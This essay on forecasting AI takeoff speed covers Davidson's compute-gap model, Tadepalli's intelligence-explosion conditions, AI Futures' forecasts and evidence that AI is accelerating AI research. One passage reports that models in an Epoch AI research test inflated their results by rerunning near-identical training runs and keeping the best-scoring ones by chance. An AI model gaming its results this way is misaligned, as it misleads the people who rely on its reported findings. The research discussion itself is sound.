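Scott Alexander argued against such forecasts in general in the Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-curve). Every exponential trend ends eventually, he argued, but that is no reason to expect it to end now. The UN kept predicting that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters kept predicting the same for the growth of solar power, but both trends continued for years. Alexander put Ge and colleagues' paper at the top of a list of such mistakes.

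Alexander thinks anyone who predicts a bend should explain what will cause it. An epidemiologist can do this, because an epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect. When forecasters lack that kind of knowledge, Alexander defaults to Lindy's law, by which a trend that has lasted t years has a t/(t + s) chance of lasting at least s more. By this rule, if AI's current era of scaling began in 2019, it has an even chance of lasting another seven years and a 22% chance of ending within two.

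The forecast from Lindy's law depends heavily on what counts as the trend. Seven years is a fair age for rapid improvement of any kind. The faster doubling of time horizons began only in about 2024, so by the same rule it has an even chance of changing within roughly two years, and that change could be another acceleration. Lindy's law is a reasonable argument against being sure of a plateau, but it provides little support for any particular growth rate.

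The best reply to Alexander is that progress from expanding reinforcement learning should slow once it takes up a large share of developers' compute. Developers could expand it very quickly while its share was small. If it uses 1% of the total, making it ten times larger raises the total by 9%. If it uses half, the same expansion multiplies the total by 5.5, so reinforcement learning can then grow only about as fast as the whole compute budget.

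This argument predicts a return to slower exponential growth, which is milder than a plateau, but METR's November data do not show even that slowdown. The reasoning about reinforcement learning may still be correct, because another source of progress could have compensated. Pretraining is a candidate, since it began to improve much faster in 2026.

### The break in OpenAI's loss record

Pachocki's loss record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period came mostly from later stages of training. The loss fell sharply from GPT-5.3 onward.

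Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated the sevenfold acceleration by fitting the record with two lines that meet in February 2026. They left out OpenAI's unreleased internal model, whose loss is lower still. Extending the 2022–2025 line through 2026 would have produced a badly wrong forecast, despite the long, steady record behind it.

One explanation for the break is fairly ordinary. *gw's Shortform* (2026) notes that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. It may then have solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. If so, much of the drop is catching up, and the pace should slow when that is over. Lorica reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects more to come and thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could arrive as early as 2027, with AI contributing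 to the discoveries.

The measure may also exaggerate the change, because newer models train on more code and OpenAI tests them on code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tested the base versions of 19 openly available reasoning models on code, web text and other material. The choice of text made little difference to the overall results, which weakens this objection but doesn't rule it out for OpenAI's models.

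General capability did not show the same break. According to a METR research note on the discrepancy, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the Epoch index and METR's own index, MCI, had stayed on trend. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, so it would miss such differences.

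Ivanov's results show that models can improve substantially without a lower loss. Among open models, scores on the Epoch index rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss, about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved. At OpenAI, the share of progress that came with lower loss was probably smaller before 2026, since its models improved greatly while their loss hardly changed. If that share was small, multiplying it by seven may still not make it stand out on a noisy index.

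### The same curve on a different calendar

OpenAI plotted its losses against dates, and Raschka would like to see them plotted against training compute. Without that chart, outsiders can't tell whether the relationship between compute and loss changed or OpenAI just increased its compute faster.

The same scaling curve could produce both of OpenAI's trends. Under the 2020 scaling law, in which ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11%, lowering a loss of 0.90 by 0.022 in a year takes about 0.2 OOMs of additional effective compute, and lowering it by 0.156 takes about 1.6. These figures are rough because the law comes from different models and different text. But a forecaster who knew the curve exactly and assumed that effective compute would keep growing by 0.2 OOMs a year could still have misjudged when models would reach each later loss.

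The lag between abilities depends just as much on the doubling time. METR has found similar exponential trends in several fields and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If one field's horizon is a thousandth of another's, it is ten doublings behind. Reaching the other field's current level takes almost six years if horizons double every seven months, and three years if they double every 3.6 months. If the faster rate applies only to work that a computer can check, a field that depends on judgment could still need almost six years to reach programming's current level.

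## Turning the spread between tasks into years: Davidson's compute-gap model

Forecasting the length of takeoff from the spread between task curves requires estimating how many OOMs of effective compute separate early tasks from late ones across the whole economy, and how fast developers will achieve that increase. The clearest attempt is still Davidson's report, which the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) published in June 2023. Its figures mostly date from 2022, when Google's PaLM was the largest training run.

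### The effective FLOP gap

The effective FLOP gap is how much more effective compute is needed for AI that can readily do all cognitive tasks than for AI that can readily do 20% of them. "Readily" means employers would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. Cognitive tasks include the mental parts of manual jobs, such as working out why a pipe leaks, but not the physical parts.

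Davidson measures effective compute by the number of operations that 2020 algorithms would have needed. An earlier report by Ajeya Cotra, which compared AI training with the computation done by brains and by evolution, gave a median of 10^35 for AI that transforms the economy. Davidson added one OOM because AI that can do every cognitive task is harder to build, which made the median guess 10^36. Training PaLM took about 3 × 10^24 operations, so the gap could be at most about 11.5 OOMs. Davidson also doubted that a model trained with 300 times PaLM's compute could do 20% of tasks, which lowers the limit to about nine.

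The full text, *Takeoff speeds report*, gives several other kinds of evidence, each with a weight from 1 to 5:

| Evidence | Suggested gap in OOMs | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between benchmarks and fields | about 5 | 4 |
| Progress within one field | about 5 | 3 |
| Long-horizon training | over 5 | 2 |
| Brain size across species | about 3 | 2 |
| Brain size among people | 2 to 3 | 3 |
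| Difficulty of automating part of a job | smaller | 4 |

The benchmark figure starts from Finnveden's extrapolations, in which language models solve some benchmarks four to five OOMs of compute before others. Davidson cut this to three because newer scaling laws predict more improvement from each OOM. He then added two, which is a guess, because paid work is more varied than benchmarks, bringing the total to five.

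The evidence on progress within a field comes mainly from comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3, which used about 2.5 OOMs more effective compute. Davidson guessed that AI able to do 20% of language tasks would need two more improvements of that size, or five OOMs, to do them all. The gap looks much smaller in the board game Go, where about 2,800 rating points separate an intermediate amateur from the world's best player, and each doubling of training compute added 300 to 700 points to DeepMind's program. At that rate, crossing the range takes four to nine doublings, or one to three OOMs.

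"Horizon" here means how long a model has to act before a developer can tell whether a change to it was an improvement. If AI can learn 20% of tasks from ten-second trials but needs month-long trials for the rest, then the rest require over five OOMs more training compute. Davidson gave this argument low weight because it is unclear whether the concept of a horizon describes real training.

The last row in the table is an argument for a narrow gap. Suppose jobs draw on 100 small tasks, each job needs 90 of them, and an employer can't use AI on a job until the AI can do 80 of the 90. If AI learns the small tasks in random order, it is of little use in any job until it knows about 89 of the 100, and it can do nearly all jobs after learning 11 more. Businesses could reorganize to use AI earlier, but reorganizing often takes decades, and Davidson expected takeoff to be over sooner.

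Davidson's overall estimate was four OOMs, with anything from one to eight plausible.

### Brains and benchmarks

The low estimates of the gap come from comparing human brain sizes. Among people, a 10% larger brain is associated with roughly 4.5 more IQ points. A tenfold increase is about 24 increases of 10%, so if the pattern held that far, it would add about 110 points, enough to raise an IQ from 45 to 155. *Takeoff speeds report* treats that range as wide enough to take AI from performing under 20% of tasks to performing all of them. A model with ten times as many parameters needs about 100 times the training compute, which gives a gap of two OOMs. But people with larger brains don't have longer childhoods in which to learn. If AI likewise needs no extra data, the gap is only one OOM, and halving the IQ range reduces it to half an OOM.

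This calculation assumes that intelligence has one dimension, and that AI finds tasks difficult in the same order as people do. A pocket calculator is a counterexample, because it can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 can't do in their head. The benchmark evidence doesn't depend on this assumption, because it compares the points at which AI itself masters different tasks. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* adds a historical example. People may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most workers were farmers, with methods that came nowhere near automating all of them.

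Davidson raised the brain estimates to two or three OOMs to allow for this problem, but a reviewer of the draft did not think that was enough. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* argues that the brain and benchmark figures are both lower bounds, and that one should take the largest of several lower bounds instead of averaging them. The objection is sound and points to a gap of at least five OOMs. The gap could even be eight, because game-playing systems can need far more training than language models of similar size. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, had about as many parameters as the first GPT but took four OOMs more compute to train. If some paid work needs training like AlphaStar's, those four OOMs may come on top of the spread among language tasks. The difficulty of partial automation is a reason to expect a smaller gap, so a gap of four OOMs is a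 reasonable compromise, though it isn't derived from a calculation.

The reviewer also objected to using progress within a single field. AI had already passed the best people in some fields while barely starting in others, so the compute needed to go from beginner to expert level in one field is weak evidence of how much compute requirements differ between fields. The comparisons based on GPT-2 and Go are mostly evidence about the slopes of the task curves, but the effective FLOP gap depends mainly on how far apart the curves' midpoints are.

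### From four OOMs to three years

Three quantities multiply to give the effective compute of the largest training run:

effective compute = efficiency of algorithms × operations per dollar × dollars spent

Their growth rates, measured in OOMs a year, therefore add. Davidson assumed that investment would surge at a "wake-up" point, when AI could readily do about 6% of tasks. After that, algorithms would double in efficiency every 2.2 years, and worldwide spending on AI chips would double every three years. Operations per dollar would also double every three years at first, then faster. Together these total about 0.4 OOMs a year. Developers can temporarily raise this to 0.7 by devoting a larger share of the world's chips to one training run. Growth averages about 0.5 OOMs a year over a four-OOM gap, so crossing it takes eight years.

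The temporary boost matters most when the gap is narrow. Davidson estimated that a two-OOM gap would take only two to three years to cross, because the larger share of chips alone could cover half of it.

The eight-year figure doesn't include any help from AI. To add it, Davidson built a simulation called the Full Takeoff Model, with separate equations for the production of goods and services, chip research and AI research. At each step, the simulation calculates the effective compute of the largest training run, the share of tasks AI can do with that much compute, and how much this speeds up research and economic growth. Faster research then increases effective compute in the next step.

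If AI takes over a share s of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, so output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − s). Davidson's best guess is that even unlimited AI labor could raise output by at most the cube of that factor, because the remaining human tasks become bottlenecks. On this estimate, automating half of the tasks would multiply output by between two and eight. This gain is immediate, but the model also assumes that further discoveries become progressively harder.

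| Calculation | Gap in OOMs | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Simple division, no help from AI | 4 | 8 years |
| Full model, no help from AI | 4 | 12 years |
| Full model, with help from AI | 4 | 5 years |
| Typical result over many simulations | 3.3 | 4 years |
| Same, if research may be easier to automate than other work | 3.3 | 3 years |

Without AI's help, takeoff takes longer in the full model than under simple division because the full model includes more bottlenecks. The last two rows are medians from a Monte Carlo analysis, which ran the model 10,000 times with randomly chosen inputs. Davidson rejected inputs implying that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, which lowered the median gap to 3.3 OOMs. If research is easier to automate, AI will already be speeding it up considerably by the time AI can do 20% of the economy's tasks.

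The final median is 2.9 years, and the 10th percentile is 0.8 years. The 90th percentile is 12.5 years in the report's table of results but about 11 in its text. Another version, in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, has a median of 3.6 years. Davidson's personal estimate, which allows for delays and sudden jumps that the model omits, has a median of three years, but with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years.

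The most important input was the compute needed for AI that can do everything. When the median requirement was about 10^31 operations instead of 10^36, the median takeoff fell to 1.7 years. A lower requirement limits the width of the gap and leaves developers more room to increase their share of the world's chips while they cross it.

### The curve between 20% and 100%

In the best-guess scenario, AI can do 20% of tasks at 10^32 operations and 100% at 10^36. The simulation also needs the share at every point in between. *Takeoff speeds report* calls its method for filling these in "pretty hacky". The code divides the gap into seven equal steps on a logarithmic scale and places the other shares at fixed numbers of steps from the top:

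| Share of tasks AI can do | Effective compute in operations |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10^30 |
| 5% | 10^30.6 |
| 10% | 10^31.1 |
| 20% | 10^32 |
| 50% | 10^33.7 |
| 100% | 10^36 |

The share rises fastest in the top half and then stops at 100%, with no long tail of difficult tasks. Normally distributed midpoints would instead produce an S-shaped curve.

At a constant speed, the shape between the two endpoints would make no difference, since four OOMs at 0.5 a year is eight years on any path. It matters once AI speeds up research. If research goes 1/(1 − s) times as fast when AI can do a share s of the tasks, then

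takeoff time ≈ time without AI's help × average share of tasks AI still can't do

where the average is taken over the distance in OOMs. If the share rises in a straight line from 20% to 100%, the average left over is 40%, so the full model's 12 years become 4.8. Davidson notes that a toy calculation of this kind closely matches the simulation's 2.5-fold speedup.

The same formula gives a rough idea of how much the shape matters:

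| Path from 20% to 100% over four OOMs | Average share AI can't do | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches 60% after one OOM | 30% | 3.6 years |
| Straight line | 40% | 4.8 years |
| Davidson's curve | 42% | 5.1 years |
| Reaches 60% after three OOMs | 50% | 6.0 years |

If many tasks bunch just above the 20% mark, AI starts to help sooner and takeoff is shorter. In this example, how the tasks are distributed changes the length of takeoff by a factor of 1.7, which is much less than the uncertainty about the width of the gap.

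The formula also can make a long tail of tasks less important. Suppose the last 1% of tasks requires two extra OOMs, which would take six years at the speed people could manage alone. With AI doing 99% of the research, the formula gives about three weeks. That is too fast to believe, because a single large training run takes months, but the tail could still cause much less delay than it would at a constant speed. This conclusion fails if AI research itself depends heavily on the tasks in the tail.

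Because the code keeps the gaps between tasks in fixed proportion, raising the compute requirement for the hardest tasks lowers it for the earliest ones. Suppose a user raises the requirement for the hardest tasks from 10^36 to 10^39 operations and leaves the 20% mark at 10^32. Each step widens from 0.57 OOMs to one, so the requirement for 5% of tasks falls from 10^30.6 to 10^29.5, and investors wake up about two and a half years earlier. If the user edits the code so that the requirements for the early tasks don't change, takeoff in this scenario lasts 11 years instead of 8.6. Davidson had little evidence about the shape of the curve, and later models such as *GATE* (2025) use their own mappings from effective compute to automation.

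### Disputes over the model

Davidson concedes that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. AI could reach 5% through a single success such as self-driving cars, and by 50% it might already have transformed the economy. With Davidson's curve and the formula above, takeoff lasts 7.2 years if measured from 10% of tasks, 5.1 years from 20% and 1.7 years from 50%. Paul Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff avoids choosing a share of tasks. It requires world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. But growth in output depends on adoption as well as capability.

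A narrow gap makes takeoff shorter but can make it end later. If AI that can do every task needs 10^36 operations, AI can do 20% of tasks at 10^32 with a four-OOM gap, but only at 10^34 with a two-OOM gap. In the second case people do more of the research unaided, so full automation arrives later even though the move from 20% to all tasks is quicker. Davidson concluded that, for a given difficulty of full automation, a slower takeoff means full automation arrives earlier.

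That conclusion holds in the model when only the gap changes, but in reality the cause of a wide gap may have other effects. If employers and laboratories struggle to fit AI into their work, the later tasks will take longer to automate, and partial automation will speed up research less. If a user widens the gap and makes research more dependent on the tasks that AI can't do, the model gives a slower takeoff that finishes later. Davidson's rule is therefore a useful warning about feedback, but a poor guide to revising a forecast after learning that takeoff will be slow.

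The model also leaves out data and training environments. Davidson thought this could bias the result in either direction, depending on how quickly developers can produce more of them. If the hardest tasks are those with few recorded examples, extra compute alone won't get AI across the gap. A fuller model would measure the gap in data as well as compute.

The model treats better algorithms as a multiplier on compute, so it can't represent a discovery that suddenly makes AI capable of a new kind of work. Davidson gave about a 6% chance to a jump near human level equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* considers sudden progress more likely, and names chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, as the type of trick that might soon take AI the rest of the way to full automation. Developers later turned chain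 of thought into the reasoning models behind the acceleration of 2024. This supports the reviewer's point about the limits of counting compute, although reasoning models have not produced full automation.

The reviewer also doubted that algorithmic progress works as a fixed multiplier. Published scaling laws imply that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older design, grows as compute to the power of 0.18. It would be about 150 times as large at 10^36 operations as at 10^24. Over the four OOMs of Davidson's gap, it would grow about fivefold, so one such invention would cover an extra 0.7 OOMs during takeoff.

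### How the assumptions have fared

The model's inputs grew much faster than Davidson expected. In the original interactive version, effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year, or 0.4 OOMs, before the wake-up. Epoch AI later measured four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute and about threefold annual algorithmic progress, which together make roughly twelvefold growth, or 1.1 OOMs, a year. Over the four years from 2022 to 2026, effective compute would grow from PaLM's 3 × 10^24 operations to about 10^26 at the slower rate and 6 × 10^28 at the faster one. The difference is 2.7 OOMs, two-thirds of the gap's width.

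Even the higher figure is below 10^30, the point at which AI can do its first tasks on Davidson's best-guess curve. But AI already does some paid work, including the 15.8% of freelance projects that Claude Fable 5 completed in the Center for AI Safety's test, so the curve starts at too high a level of compute. Full automation may need much less than 10^36 operations, which would bring the end of takeoff closer without changing the gap. Alternatively, the easiest tasks may be much further from the hardest than Davidson supposed, which could widen the gap.

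A 2025 update of the model took the first view. It adopted Epoch AI's growth rates and assumed that the best systems of late 2024, at about 10^27 effective operations, could do 2.5% of AI research tasks. With Davidson's spacing between tasks unchanged, this assumption lowered the requirement for full automation to about 2 × 10^32 effective operations. The faster growth alone moved full automation from 2040 to late 2034, and adding the lower requirement moved it to late 2028. In the update's central scenario, AI can do 20% of AI research tasks by the end of 2026, half by the end of 2027 and all of them during 2028. The 2.5% is a guess with a stated range of 1% to 10%, and nobody has measured the share directly.

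At 1.1 OOMs a year, a four-OOM gap would take 3.7 years to cross without AI's help, less than half of Davidson's eight years. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* forecast that effective compute would grow by more than five times a year during the crossing, and possibly by 100 times, so the recent pace is already within that range. But much of the recent growth came from larger budgets and from devoting a larger share of the world's chips to single training runs. If developers exhaust that option before AI can do 20% of tasks, it won't be available to speed up the crossing. On Davidson's original figures, losing it would lengthen the eight years to ten. The 2025 update assumed that growth in compute would slow for a similar reason, since a few more years at the same pace would require data centers costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

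The width of the gap remains untested. A first test could compare the training compute of successive models with the share of paid work they can do. On Davidson's curve, the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% on the freelance test would take about 1.4 OOMs of effective compute. If the actual increase was much smaller, the tasks are probably closer together than Davidson assumed, at least at the easy end. But freelance projects are a narrow sample, and developers would have to disclose how much compute they used.

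## Models in which AI speeds up its own progress

A forecaster can calculate the length of takeoff by dividing the distance between task curves by the speed of progress, but only if they know that speed throughout takeoff. AI that does AI research changes the speed, so takeoff could last one year or ten with the same task curves. This is the most serious objection to forecasting takeoff from the shape of the curves.

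Davidson's simulation includes this feedback, which shortens the takeoff from 12 years to five. But it combines all software progress into one number, effective compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, splits that progress into two kinds and calculates how fast each must be for AI progress to keep accelerating.

### Why neither kind of progress is enough

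In Tadepalli's model, AI research consists of a very large number of tasks. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on them per unit of computing power. An AI that writes the same code with half the computing power, or better code with the same computing power, is more efficient but no more capable.

Standard models of research add everyone's effort into one total. This implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli avoids this by treating research tasks as complements, so that extra work on one is worth little without work on the others. A number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how far a surplus on one task can make up for a shortage on another, with 0 meaning not at all. Nobody has estimated σ for AI research,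 so Tadepalli uses the value 0.61 from Epoch AI's GATE model.

A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with the number of chips and human researchers held fixed. The obstacle is that ideas get harder to find. Developers have already made many of the easy improvements, such as removing duplicate text from training data, so each further gain takes more research than the last. Progress keeps accelerating only if each gain adds more research capacity than the next one requires.

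Suppose efficiency soars but capability stalls. People still have to do the tasks that AI can't, and research output can't exceed

L/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where L is the number of human researchers and α is the share of tasks AI can do. If a laboratory has 100 researchers and AI can do half the tasks, the limit is the output of about 590 researchers, however cheap AI becomes. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 37,000. Davidson's guess that unlimited AI labor could raise output by at most the cube of 1/(1 − s) is the same formula with σ at two-thirds.

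Now suppose capability soars but efficiency stalls. Research output can't exceed

L + X

where X is the labor that AI supplies, measured in human researchers. If AI labor is worth 300 researchers, the laboratory's total is at most 400, even if AI can do every task. Teaching AI another task only spreads the same 300 more thinly.

An explosion therefore requires both limits to rise fast enough, which gives two conditions:

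efficiency returns = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research effort > 1

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort) > 1

Efficiency returns are the number of times AI labor doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Capability returns are the number of times the limit imposed by human-only tasks doubles for the same increase in effort. In the long run, the smaller of these two returns determines whether progress speeds up.

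### From time horizons to the human-only share

The shape of task curves enters through capability. Nobody has a complete record of which research tasks AI can do, so Tadepalli infers the share from METR's time horizons. The method assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. It also assumes that long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of working hours in tasks longer than T shrinks in proportion to T^(−k). The human-only share then shrinks in proportion to

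h^(−k)

where h is the horizon.

If k = 1, doubling the horizon halves the share of research hours that go to tasks AI can't do. If that share is 40% at a horizon of eight hours, it falls to 20% at 16 hours, 10% at 32 and 5% at 64. At the pace Tadepalli uses, a doubling every 131 days, those three doublings take 13 months. But part of that pace comes from growth in training compute, and training compute stays fixed in an explosion. Tadepalli attributes 46% of horizon growth to software, so with software progress alone the three doublings take 28 months.

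The table repeats the example for the values of k that Tadepalli considers, keeping the other inputs at his central estimates.

| Source of k | k | Human-only share after three doublings | Capability returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR tasks longer than one hour | 0.52 | 14% | 1.4 |
| Worked example | 1 | 5% | 2.6 |
| METR tasks longer than four hours | 1.31 | 2.6% | 3.45 |
| Programmers' own issues longer than four hours | 1.87 | 0.8% | 4.9 |

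Capability returns stay above one across the whole range, but the evidence for k is thin. The central estimate of 1.31 comes from 15 tasks, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. METR estimates that 31 of its tasks take at least eight hours, but it has measured human times for only five of them. Leaving out the unmeasured tasks could make long work look rarer than it is. METR also built its tasks to test AI, so their lengths may not match how researchers spend their time. At METR's latest horizon of 27 hours, the fitted tail would leave only about 6% of research hours to people, which is hard to believe given how AI performs on whole research projects.

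The tail may also not be Pareto. If 5% of research work is beyond AI at any horizon, the human-only share eventually stops shrinking and there is no explosion by Tadepalli's definition. But the limit on research output would be more than 2,000 times what the human staff could produce alone. Takeoff could be over long before progress reached it, so a takeoff without an explosion isn't necessarily slow.

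The sharp cutoff at the horizon is also unrealistic, because success falls gradually with task length. The gradual decline makes no difference if length alone determines the success rate and AI counts as able to do a task once it reaches some fixed rate, because horizons at different success rates grow at the same pace. In METR's tests, however, AI could usually do some tasks of a given length and not others, so people would still have to do the tasks it fails, including short ones.

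In that case, the slope of the success curve can matter more than the tail. On METR's tasks, a typical agent's log-odds of success fall by about 2 for each tenfold increase in task length, so doubling its horizon raises its log-odds by 0.6 at every length. Where AI already succeeds at most tasks, each doubling removes about 45% of the remaining failures, compared with 60% under the sharp cutoff with k = 1.31, so capability returns are about 2.3 instead of 3.45. If research were like the office tasks in MIT's study, where the best models gained only 0.41 log-odds a year, capability returns would be about 0.6, too low for an explosion. A gentle slope can therefore prevent an explosion even if the midpoints for tasks of different lengths are close together in time.

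### An explosion in half the simulations

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from ranges that cover the published estimates:

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Both | | | 49% |

In 37% of the simulations, capability improved fast enough but efficiency didn't, and in 7%, efficiency did but capability didn't. Tadepalli cautions that the 49% figure depends on the ranges he chose, so it is not the probability of an explosion. The finding that efficiency is the tighter constraint is more robust, since efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of the simulations.

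The central estimate of efficiency returns is the logarithm of yearly efficiency growth (about 2.5-fold) divided by the logarithm of yearly growth in laboratory staff (about 2.4-fold). The staff figure is fairly solid, but the efficiency figure averages four estimates that disagree widely. The most heavily weighted estimate comes from the falling price of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. Excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, that price fell 3.2-fold a year, which would put efficiency returns at 1.36.

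The lowest estimate, from a study that retrained older model designs with and without later inventions, would put them at about 0.1. Of a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, only a factor of 2.6 was independent of scale. The rest came from inventions that help more as training runs get larger. If future inventions are similar, holding compute fixed would remove much of their benefit. Averaging this estimate with the others hides a disagreement about whether past progress can be used to predict progress when compute is fixed.

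Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24%. The tail index k accounts for only 2%, and the growth rate of time horizons for almost nothing. Kinniment and colleagues' faster doubling time of 3.6 months would raise capability returns to about 4.1 but leave efficiency returns unchanged. Within this model, better data on time horizons would therefore hardly help predict an explosion, though the model's ranges don't allow for a tail of a different shape or for failures on short tasks.

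An explosion in this technical sense may also accelerate slowly at first. With returns of 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research raises the pace of progress by about 5% in the long run. With returns of 2.21, the top of the 95% interval for the lower of the two estimates, each doubling more than doubles the pace. The model doesn't give a date for the end of takeoff, because the human-only share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

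### From coding to research taste

AI Futures (2025), the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published another model in December 2025 that uses the same time horizons but links them to research speed differently. The model extends METR's trend until AI can replace a laboratory's entire coding staff. After that, progress depends mainly on research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. Faster coding lets a laboratory set up experiments sooner, but the laboratory still needs chips to run them. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable.

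The model needs a time horizon at which coding counts as automated, but there is little evidence for choosing one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, wonders whether a horizon of one month at 80% success would be enough or whether the horizon would have to be 100 years. Those lengths are about ten doublings apart, so if horizons double every 3.6 months, the choice between them shifts the forecast by about three years.

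The forecast date for automated coding also depends on the shape of the horizon trend. The forecasters expect each doubling of the horizon to come more easily than the last, because AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. Under Kokotajlo's settings, replacing that curve with a plain exponential delays the date by five years, to 2034. If the exponential doubles every four months, the date is 2030.

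Once AI has automated all AI research, further acceleration depends on whether research taste improves faster than good ideas run out. In 38% of the simulations, better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed arrive sooner than the one before. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. This result is similar to Tadepalli's, but the two percentages measure different things. Tadepalli counts superhuman taste as a gain in efficiency, and his model does not include experiments that better taste could improve.

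AI Futures also allows compute to keep growing, so takeoff can be fast without a self-sustaining loop. Under settings chosen by another author, Eli Lifland, the model gives a 26% chance that AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43% chance that this takes under three years. Lifland raised the second figure to 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. This takeoff starts and ends at higher levels of capability than Davidson's, so the durations aren't directly comparable.

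Small changes to the feedback loop have large effects on these forecasts. The group's earlier model put automated coding three to five years sooner. About two years of the change came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it has automated coding. The estimate was lowered partly because the old model left out the fact that software progress gets harder. Adding experiment compute to the model accounted for about another year.

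### Evidence from laboratories and tests

The most direct evidence of feedback comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate, that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR measured improvement with Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Other ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

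METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the acceleration came from AI.

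A change of this size would considerably alter the length of takeoff, even with the same task curves. At the pace of recent years, crossing Davidson's four-OOM gap would take about 3.7 years. It would take 2.6 years if effective compute grew 1.4 times as fast, and just under two years if it grew 1.9 times as fast.

Experiments on single research tasks also show a speedup. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model fine-tuning script run faster, with help from a randomly assigned AI. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. That is a 1.8-fold speedup from one generation of AI to a later one, but only on one task that a computer can score.

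AI does much worse when it has to carry out a whole research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which models tried to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also slowed training, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

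Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the ones that scored best by chance. People would have to check everything the models produced, a research task that AI hasn't taken over. Newer models that already had the human method still failed to match it fully, so progress seems to be limited by carrying out ideas as well as by having them.

Epoch AI set a demanding test by comparing the models with a paper that had succeeded. Many human researchers given the same 3,000 hours would probably also have failed to invent anything as good. But a study by Kirgis and colleagues supports the same conclusion. AI agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, and the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. The team's post, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, argues that success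 on narrow tasks with checkable answers is poor evidence that an agent can do research.

Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) at Google report much better results in *ScientistTwo*. They gave an AI agent 107 problems from recent papers, and it beat the best human result on 86 of them. The average improvement was 25%, and the scores held up when the team reran the agent's code. Each problem came with an established score to beat, so someone had already chosen a worthwhile question and a way to measure success. The contrast with the other two studies fits the idea that AI learns different research tasks at very different times, and that judgment comes late. If so, the tasks that hold back research may be ones that METR's time horizons barely cover.

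Tracking research tasks directly would avoid inferring capability from horizons. Epoch AI has drafted a list of more than 60 AI research tasks and rated how far current AI automates each, from 0 to 5. Anthropic has sorted its own research work into 378 categories and weighted them by staff time, but Tadepalli couldn't use the results because the company published only totals. Repeating such ratings every few months would show whether the human-only share is shrinking at the steady rate that a Pareto tail implies.

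### Experiments as a bottleneck

Tadepalli's model counts the compute that runs AI workers but leaves out the chips they need for experiments. Tadepalli names this need as one of the biggest potential obstacles to an explosion. A laboratory with a million AI researchers and a fixed number of chips may have far more ideas than it can test.

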